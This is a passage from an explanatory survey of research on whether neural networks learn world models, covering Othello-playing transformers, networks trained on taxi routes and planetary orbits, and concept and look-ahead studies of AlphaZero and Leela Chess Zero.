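In the last row, Black's move is legal only if it traps discs along another line. The rule is therefore a heuristic, and other neurons must correct it when it fails.

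Rules in later layers pick out legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" (the paper numbers the columns from 0). A disc on C0 would trap the one on D1, so whenever the rule applies, the move is legal. But the rule covers only one way C0 can be legal. The board has 960 such patterns, counting every playable square, direction and number of trapped discs. Each of the network's eight layers has 2,048 neurons of this type, so there is room for a separate rule for every pattern. A reader of the report by Lin and colleagues commented that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best solution available to a network of this design.

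Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth layer, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well, with an $R^2$ above 0.7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced well-predicted neurons in all layers with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

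A more specific test gave weaker results. The researchers chose a pattern that makes a move to a particular square legal, such as a diagonal, and deleted the neurons whose rules matched it. Outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of positions where the diagonal made it legal, but in only 8% of positions where a row or column did instead. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the diagonal positions, so something else in the network must also support it.

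### A board built from rules

The local rules and the board encoding are compatible. Rules in the early layers build the encoding from the moves, and rules in the sixth and seventh layers use it to find legal moves. Singh and colleagues also fitted trees to the board as encoded in the activations, and these predicted the neurons' activity about as well as trees fitted to the true board.

They also found no sign of a second copy of the board. After they deleted the directions their linear probe used in the sixth layer, a newly trained probe did no better than chance. This test could have missed a nonlinear copy.

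The network doesn't always need the whole board, though. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest at which the network's predictions were all legal. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read, and this became more common as the game went on. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough late in the game. But editing the encoded board still worked in the second half of the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network may use both simpler rules and the full board.

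A very small network can encode the board in a readable form without using it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a one-layer network that chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read about 91% of squares after that layer, well above Garg's floor of 0.81, but editing the encoded board barely affected the network's predictions. A failed intervention is usually weak evidence, but the same method worked on a four-layer network, which suggests that the smaller network relies on something else.

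Whether Othello-GPT has a world model depends partly on the definition. It represents the state of the board and uses that representation, which is enough to meet the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025. The fuller definition also requires a representation of how the state changes. The direction for discs that have just turned over is some evidence that Othello-GPT has one, but the rules found so far only approximate the effect of a move and could fail on unusual arrangements of discs. A test of what Othello networks transfer to new tasks is described with the planetary orbits.

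### One network, several games

If the board encoding is separate from the rules, a network that learns two games should be able to use the same encoding for both. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this by training networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two end discs of a trapped line turn over, so the result differs from ordinary Othello when a move traps three or more discs in a line.
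- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player can move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.
- Iago has the same rules as Othello, but scrambled names for the squares.

The networks used a largely shared encoding. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in NoMidFlip or DelFlank nearly as well as a probe trained on that game. The results for Iago show that the encoding depends very little on what the squares are called. The directions representing each square in Iago had an average similarity of only 0.03 to those for Othello, on a scale where 1 means identical. A single rotation of the whole set raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. Rotating the activations as well made the network respond to an Othello game with the corresponding Iago moves.

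Many move lists are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles these lists to a few components in its fourth and fifth layers. One component in the fourth layer responds mainly on squares that differ between the two games, and an attention head in the fifth passes the information on. When a list was legal in both games, 48% of the probability the network assigned to moves legal in only one game went to Othello moves. The researchers could raise that share to 68% or cut it to 1% by pushing these components in one direction or the other. A similar intervention on another attention head had no effect.

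The network processed DelFlank differently. Only about 19 in 20 million random DelFlank games would still be legal in Othello at the tenth move, so a long list of moves that fits both games is almost certainly from Othello. On such lists, probes could read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing the network towards DelFlank in its second layer raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%, while the same push in the fifth layer had little effect on the network's moves. The network seems to represent mainly one game's board from its early layers when the other game is very unlikely.

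These experiments show that one encoding can work for several sets of rules, but not how the network computes that encoding. They also tested only mixtures with equal numbers of games from two rule sets.

### Larger language models

For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, which each have about seven billion weights. After training on the full set of random games, all seven produced illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they produced two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6%.

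Earlier training on ordinary language often made learning harder. When trained on 200,000 random games, a Llama 2 network without language training made illegal moves 17% of the time, compared with 33% for the pretrained version. The difference disappeared when they were trained on the full dataset.

Yuan and Søgaard looked for a mapping that would line up one model's activations with another's, rather than probing the models for the board, and found similarities of 69% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier probes. But the models in this comparison had seen only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Networks can therefore have similar activations long before they have learned the rules. The similarity might come from anything they all represent, such as which squares players have already used.

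### Illegal moves

Othello-GPT never encountered an illegal move in training, so its response to one tests what it has learned about the rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, first had the network generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. Of these games, 885 were legal throughout, which implies roughly one illegal move in 500. The risk of an illegal move grew as the games went on.

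The researchers then took computer-generated games of random legal moves and replaced one move with an illegal one. Some of the illegal moves were on occupied squares, some trapped no discs, and some were legal only for the other player. Given one legal and one illegal move, a linear probe of the activations after the move scored the illegal one as more likely to be illegal 94% of the time. A second probe, which also had to identify the type of violation, was right 78% of the time.

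This second probe did worst on occupied squares, even though they should be the easiest to detect from the input. The network's vocabulary leaves out the four starting squares, so a move to an occupied square always repeats a name already in the list. Simple cues in the input are therefore unlikely to explain all of the probes' success, although Cao and colleagues did not compute a floor.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and compares this with the usual shift at that stage of a legal game. The shifts tended to be smaller after an illegal move. Given one legal and one illegal move, the detector picked out the illegal one 68% of the time, or 75% when it used sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. They did not intervene on the activations, so it is unknown whether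 these differences affect the moves the network predicts next.

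## Planetary orbits and city streets: prediction with and without the underlying law

A network can predict a sequence almost perfectly without representing the system behind it in one consistent way. Keyon Vafa of Harvard University and his colleagues argued this in two studies, one of taxi routes and one of planetary orbits, where researchers can compare what the network learned with the true street map and the law of gravity. The orbit study started a dispute, still unresolved, about whether such tests measure what a network has learned or destroy it.

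### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions. They used data on taxi rides to generate routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and the compass direction of every move, but not the intersections along the way. There were three training sets. The first contained the shortest routes, the second imitated traffic by using routes that would be shortest if some streets were longer or shorter, and the third contained random walks.

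The networks were good route planners. For pairs of places that they had not seen in training, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of those from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. They also did well on two tests that Othello-GPT had passed. Their top choice for the next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe correctly identified the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

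But legal next steps can be weak evidence. Vafa and his colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random ignores the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both, so a network with a consistent map should accept the same ones. Compression precision measures how often it does. Routes that lead to different places should differ in some of their continuations, and distinction recall is the share of these real differences that the network's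 predictions reflect.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with imitated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The values in the first column are rounded, and no network was perfect. All three networks often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

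Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes. They kept every intersection in its true position and added a false street only when a route would not fit without one. Some streets on the resulting map were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets below. To check whether occasional mistakes could produce such a map, they took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map they drew from these routes was much closer to the real one.

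### Detours

The researchers also tested the networks with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the network continue. The table shows how many routes were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with imitated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
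| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-route training sequences average about 40 items, so when 1% of turns are detours, roughly a third of routes contain one. A fall from 99% to 69% means nearly all of those routes failed. This network had never seen a route recover from a wrong turn, so any detour was unfamiliar to it. But a network with a usable map could plan a new route from any intersection.

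The random-walk network handled detours well even though it treated routes to the same place differently about half the time. An inconsistent map therefore doesn't always make navigation fragile.

The same contrast appeared in Othello. A network trained on random games did well on the compression and distinction tests and kept making legal moves after detours, while one trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explained that random play can show a network every possible move, including bad ones that champions would avoid.

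The design of transformers may contribute to the problem. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can look back at any earlier item in its input, so ordinary training doesn't push it to condense a route into a single record of the current position. A recurrent network has to condense the route because it reads one item at a time and carries forward only a fixed number of values. Teoh and colleagues added a second training task, which is to predict the transformer's next activations from its current activations and the next item. They proved that a network that fully succeeds at both tasks keeps all the past information relevant to predicting the future.

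A related approach has helped only slightly with the taxi routes. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes transformers trained to predict several turns ahead, with an extra term that ties these predictions to the network's later activations. When the transformers were trained to predict eight turns ahead, the average similarity between activations for different routes to the same place rose from 0.69 to 0.85. The predictions for such routes did not become much more consistent, as compression precision rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. With 1% detours, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%.

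### A network that predicts orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

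They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of either a week or six months. Transformers usually read their input as tokens, items from a fixed list, so they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance between the Earth and the Sun) and gave each bin its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens.

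On solar systems held back from training, the network's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. A high score is easy to get here because planets move only a little between most observations. Repeating the last position would score about 0.998, measured against each orbit's average position. The network's squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last one. Even 100 steps ahead, its error was about 1,000 times smaller than if it had assumed that the planet stayed still.

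### The inductive bias probe

To find out what the network had learned beyond predicting orbits, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned new tasks. If the network has learned how a system works, its inductive bias should favour rules that depend on the system's state. The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations as ordinary probes do. For a game such as Othello, it works like this:

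1. Choose the state to test for. In Othello, the input $x$ is a list of moves and its state $\phi(x)$ is the resulting board.
2. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the state, by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1. Label 100 lists of moves in this way to make a small dataset, $D$.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on those 100 examples, and record its answers $\hat m_D(x)$ for other lists of moves.
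4. Repeat this for 100 such tasks, each time starting from the original network, and compare the answers for many pairs of lists.

The labels are random, so a board that wasn't in the dataset has no correct answer. The researchers instead check whether the answers follow the state, using two measures:

$$\text{R-IB}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\}\;\big|\;\phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big]$$

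$$\text{D-IB}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\}\;\big|\;\phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of inputs and tasks. R-IB measures how often inputs in the same state get the same answer, and D-IB measures how often inputs in different states get different answers. Both are necessary, because a network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. Two different states are randomly given the same label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a D-IB of only about 0.5 by this formula. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

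A simple test case is a walker on a line of five squares, who starts on the first square and can move left, move right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square, so they should get the same answer in every task. All the networks had learned to predict only legal moves, but after fine-tuning, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer had the lowest scores of the five designs tested, as one would expect from Teoh and colleagues' argument.

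The orbit test needed a different version because a planet's position, velocity and mass vary continuously, so two states almost never match exactly. Each task was a linear function of the state. The researchers checked whether the network gave similar answers for two inputs whenever a reference model with access to the true state did so. Often it did not, and it also gave similar answers for very different states. The result was much the same for a network trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, even though its fine-tuning data included two points from every orbit in the test.

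### Five false laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the orbit network to predict the force. In one test, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

A larger test used only the strength of the force, in 10,000 simulated systems with one planet each. The researchers trained the network on 9,000 of them, plus two points from each of the remaining 1,000. Masses don't change along an orbit, so in those last 1,000 systems the network only had to work out how the force varies with distance. The researchers then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the network's predictions. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 test points and got five different formulas. All were wrong, and three did not include distance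 at all. One of them was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

As a check, the researchers applied the same search to a simple model that used the true state and predicted the force from the two most similar known cases. The search found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The experiment shows that the fine-tuned network did not follow Newton's law, but it does not show that the network contained five other laws. Although the paper calls the samples "galaxies", all five came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network. If the network's predictions follow no simple formula, the search may settle on a different poor fit for each sample.

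The researchers also gave three general language models from 2025 a planet's positions and 10 of its 450 force values, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, but the researchers had not told the models in the prompt that the numbers were forces.

### Wrong boards that allow the right moves

Vafa and colleagues applied the same probe to Othello networks, whose top choices were legal more than 99% of the time. The transformer had an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves did not make the network more likely to base new rules on the board.

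The transformer instead seems to have used something related to the legal moves. Different boards can allow the same moves, and for pairs of such boards the transformer's D-IB was only 0.46, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four designs showed the same pattern. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the full board. The boards produced by one design, Mamba, were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves.

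These results seem to conflict with the linear probes that read nearly every square from Othello-GPT, but the two methods test different things. A linear probe shows that the board can be read from the activations, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network bases a new rule on the board after only 100 examples. The inductive bias test also covered only openings of up to ten moves, all taken from reorderings of the same ten moves. Vafa and colleagues chose these so that the network could not identify a board from the occupied squares alone.

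Other tasks in the same paper show that the pretrained networks had learned something useful about the board. After fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. It identified whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board with 97% accuracy, compared with 86%. Networks that did better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on these tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97, though the comparison included only a few networks.

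### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that design choices explain the orbit network's failure. They begin with its tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random list of numbers, so nothing indicates that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and the network has to learn the order from the data. When they fitted a linear probe to the learned numbers, it predicted the true coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86. The learned numbers captured the rough layout but not the detail, so points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. A network with such imprecise positions would struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

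In small experiments with simple waves, the researchers found that the error in the map followed

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. By this formula, ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. For 7,000 bins, the benefit of more data shrank as the dataset grew.

Using the coordinates themselves as input avoids the problem, because nearby positions then have similar values from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than tokens. Liu's team traced this to errors that build up when the network uses its own predictions as input, until the simulated planet falls into its sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to past positions during training, which trained the network to correct small errors. With a suitable amount of noise,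 continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of data the team tested.

Even then, the network seemed to rely more on Kepler's ellipses than on Newton's force law. When it could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two positions, the result was reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

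The equations of motion explain why a short context favours forces. Let $\vec r_t$ be the planet's current position, $\vec v$ its velocity, $\vec a$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between observations. For a short time step, the next and previous positions are

$$\vec r_{t+\Delta t} \approx \vec r_t + \vec v\,\Delta t + \tfrac12\vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

$$\vec r_{t-\Delta t} \approx \vec r_t - \vec v\,\Delta t + \tfrac12\vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

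Adding the two equations cancels the velocity, which leaves

$$\vec r_{t+\Delta t} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-\Delta t} + \vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

The network already has both positions on the right-hand side, so it only has to compute the acceleration, which by Newton's second law is the force divided by the planet's mass.

For example, suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in the units Liu and colleagues use. It is now at (1, 0), and one time step of 0.2 ago it was at (0.98, −0.20). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20), but its true next position is (0.98, 0.20). The difference, (−0.04, 0), points towards the sun and equals the acceleration, (−1, 0), multiplied by 0.2².

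With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it without calculating a force. Fitting the ellipse also gave more accurate predictions. If each position contains an independent random error of typical size $\sigma$, doubling one position and subtracting another produces an error of about $2.2\sigma$, whereas fitting a curve to 100 positions averages out much of the error. Ordinary training rewards accurate prediction, so it does little to favor calculating forces when the network has a long context.

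The original data made forces especially hard to find. Over one week, the Sun's gravity changes the Earth's position by about 0.0145 AU compared with straight-line motion. Each bin was 0.0143 AU wide, so the effect is about one bin for the Earth and about 27 times smaller for Jupiter. With six-month steps, the Earth covers half its orbit between observations, and the short-step formula no longer works. A network would have to combine many past positions to estimate the force.

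Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which can detect information that a network doesn't use. Their data was simplified and had a single time step, and they did not repeat the original transfer test. The star's pull was the same in every simulation, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position. Their results show that a transformer can represent how gravity varies with distance, but not that it has learned the role of mass or would apply Newton's law to a new task.

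*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports another network that followed one of Kepler's laws. The researchers trained it on simulated positions and velocities without physical labels, then compared frequencies in its internal representations with the sizes of the orbits. Under Kepler's third law, frequency is proportional to orbit size raised to the power −1.5, and the fitted power was −1.4991. This close match is weak evidence that the network represents forces, because any network that predicts repeating orbits well needs to represent how often each one repeats, and those frequencies follow Kepler's law in the data.

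### Whether fine-tuning erases the physics

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) makes a different objection, arguing that the orbit network had learned about forces but lost this information during fine-tuning.

They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of predicting the force in 50 test sets outside the training range. Predictions from a linear probe on the frozen network's activations correlated with the true force at 0.91. A linear probe on the raw input reached only 0.45, so the force was much easier to read from the activations than from the input. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true force. Fine-tuning just the last layer gave 0.65.

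Internò and colleagues then found that fine-tuning had altered the network's later layers most. The units whose weights changed most had become less closely related to the planet's speed and its distance from the star, while their relation to mass had hardly changed. The researchers argue that the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, was too uniform for the network to preserve what it had learned.

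This explanation fits the test on our solar system, where all the planets orbit the same star. It is less convincing for the larger test of force strength, because Vafa and colleagues report drawing those stars' masses from a wide range. The formula Internò's team recovered from their linear probe is also only partly right. It adds a $1/r^2$ term to a remainder that depends on distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies $1/r^2$ by the masses.

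The two sets of results are compatible, because fine-tuning can fail to build on information that a network already has. They leave open whether transfer should be the test of understanding.

### Training with more physics

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) returned to fine-tuning and tested whether different pretraining would help. They used a transformer of about the same size as the original, again with 7,000 bins per coordinate, but trained it on only 100,000 simulated orbits.

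One version also had to predict each planet's angular momentum during training, which depends on the planet's mass, distance from the star and sideways speed, and stays constant along an orbit. In forecasts of 128 steps, the extra task cut the average squared error from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², although the ordinary network's results varied widely between its three training runs. The researchers later compared five runs of each version with a control that had to predict a quantity that isn't constant. Training with angular momentum beat ordinary training in all five comparisons but beat the control in only three, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from learning a conserved quantity.

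Better forecasts did not always obey the laws of physics more closely. Another version of the network recorded each planet's position relative to its star. Christou and colleagues added a task in which this network predicted changes in its own activations from a planet's movement. The task cut the squared error of the forecasts from 0.20 to 0.14 AU², but the angular momentum of the predicted orbits drifted from its starting value by 0.73 on the researchers' scale, up from 0.45.

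The same combination of relative positions and activation prediction helped most when the researchers fine-tuned the networks to predict forces, using 25 labelled points per orbit. They scored how closely the predicted direction matched the true one, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Across 16 pairings of planet and time step, the network with the combination averaged 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary network. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the averages were 0.41 and 0.27. The researchers pretrained each network only once, and even the best scores are low for such a simple rule, since the force always points straight at the star.

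## Chess and Go: human concepts, calculation and unexpected failures

The strongest neural networks for chess and Go learned mostly from games they played against themselves, whereas the orbit network learned from simulations that researchers prepared. Programs built on these game-playing networks now beat the best human players. Researchers have found many human chess concepts in the networks, as well as evidence that one of them considers moves several turns ahead. The networks also fail in ways that are surprising given their strength. A chess network can find a forced checkmate partway through its computation and then output a different move, and a superhuman Go program loses to a strategy that amateurs can beat.

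### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without training on any human games. Its network takes a position as input and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the result of the game.

Before each move, AlphaZero examines possible continuations using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The search follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the network hasn't yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its estimate for every move along the line. It then starts again from the current position. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's design, chooses which move to follow. At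 each position, it picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q+cP\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+N}$$

where $Q$ is the average value found so far after that move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, $P$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $T$ is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and $c$ sets how much the search explores.

Suppose that $c$ is 2 and the search has tried moves from a position 100 times. A move with a policy probability of 0.60, 90 visits and an average value of 0.10 scores 0.10 + 2 × 0.60 × 10/91, or about 0.23. A move with a probability of 0.03, two visits and an average value of 0.50 scores 0.50 + 2 × 0.03 × 10/3, or 0.70. The search therefore tries the unlikely move next. Enough search can override the policy in this way, but the search may take a long time to try a good move with a low probability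 for the first time.

The network starts with random weights and plays against itself, using the search to choose each move. Training then adjusts the policy towards the share of search visits each move received, and the value towards the result of the game. The search usually plays better than the policy alone, so the policy learns from a somewhat stronger player, and a better policy makes the next search stronger.

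### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Unlike the masters in Chase and Simon's memory experiments, AlphaZero never learned from games between people. If its network still represents the concepts in chess books, those concepts probably reflect something about chess itself and not only the habits of human players.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used linear probes to look for these concepts. Some were simple, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no opposing pawn can stop). Others were broader, such as mobility, which measures how freely the pieces can move, and an overall evaluation of the position. Older chess engines already had hand-written rules for many of the concepts, so a computer could label positions automatically. The probes were sparse, meaning each used only a few activations, which limits how much a probe can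 compute on its own. The researchers, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained probes for every concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from its input, so the network must have computed something relevant to these concepts. But the predictions were imperfect, and AlphaZero's version of a concept may differ from the human one. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a second training run, the concepts developed in a very similar way.

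McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value output from sets of human concepts, and tracked each concept's weight during training. Early in training, material, the total worth of each side's remaining pieces, was the most important concept. King safety and mobility became important much later. The network that learned about plants and animals also learned simple distinctions first, although the theory for that network doesn't cover self-play.

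Many concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. The researchers studied these changes mainly in openings, the first moves of a game, where they could compare AlphaZero with records of top-level human play. Separate training runs developed similarly to one another, but they did not repeat the history of human openings.

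McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only correlation. The same is true of the weights in their analysis of the value output. A side with more material often has more mobility too, so a concept can help predict the network's evaluation without contributing to it.

A study of the board game Hex came closer to testing whether a network uses such concepts. Hex players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges. One of the first patterns beginners learn is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces are separated by two empty cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) built 100 boards for each such pattern. An AlphaZero-style program could win on these boards only by making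 the right replies.

By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win. With search, it began to pass tests of this ability earlier in training than the policy did alone. This suggests that the search finds a pattern first and the network then learns it from the search. The study did not include interventions, and every test board required the program to stop an opponent who was about to win, so a general tendency to block might explain part of the result.

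### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that are missing from human chess, and then tried to teach them to people. Their method had three stages:

1. **Finding a concept.** The researchers represented each concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activations. They searched for the $v$ with the smallest $\lVert v\rVert_1$ (the sum of the sizes of its entries) that met a set of constraints defining the concept. Minimising this sum sets most of the entries to zero. A concept can apply to a single position, but the researchers mainly wanted concepts behind plans, so they also used sequences of moves from AlphaZero's search.
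2. **Checking that it is new.** They compared the activations produced by AlphaZero's games with those produced by human games, and kept only directions containing information found in AlphaZero's. The human games were the more varied of the two as input, so greater variety in AlphaZero's games can't explain the difference.
3. **Checking that it can be taught.** They tested whether another network with no knowledge of the concept could learn it and use it on a task, and discarded concepts that failed.

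They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture the pawn on h5 with White's rook and continue attacking on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues describe this as the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters worked on the puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, and their comments suggested that they also understood the plans behind them. Many of the new concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional chess principles. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas usually matter in a given kind of position, whereas AlphaZero did not learn these expectations from people.

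With only four players, the study can't give a reliable estimate of how much such teaching helps on average. Comparing scores before and after training also can't separate the effect of a concept from that of practice or closer attention. The scores measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the grandmasters won more games. Since the researchers had already removed concepts that another network couldn't learn, the results don't show what proportion of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They do show that the method can produce material that at least a few experts seem to learn from.

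### Looking ahead without a search

AlphaZero and Leela look ahead using a search outside the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network had also learned to look ahead internally or instead relied on heuristics about the current position, such as a preference for attacking two pieces at once. They turned off the search and used only the policy, which on its own has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

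Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares matter at each stage of the computation. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each had one winning move and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

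Their first test used activation patching. They made small changes to each position, such as removing a piece, and kept the changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but not the smaller network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability Leela gives it.

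In the early layers, the square that the researchers had altered mattered most, as expected, and in the late layers, the destination of the first move did. In between, the destination of the third move was unusually important. Patching this square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

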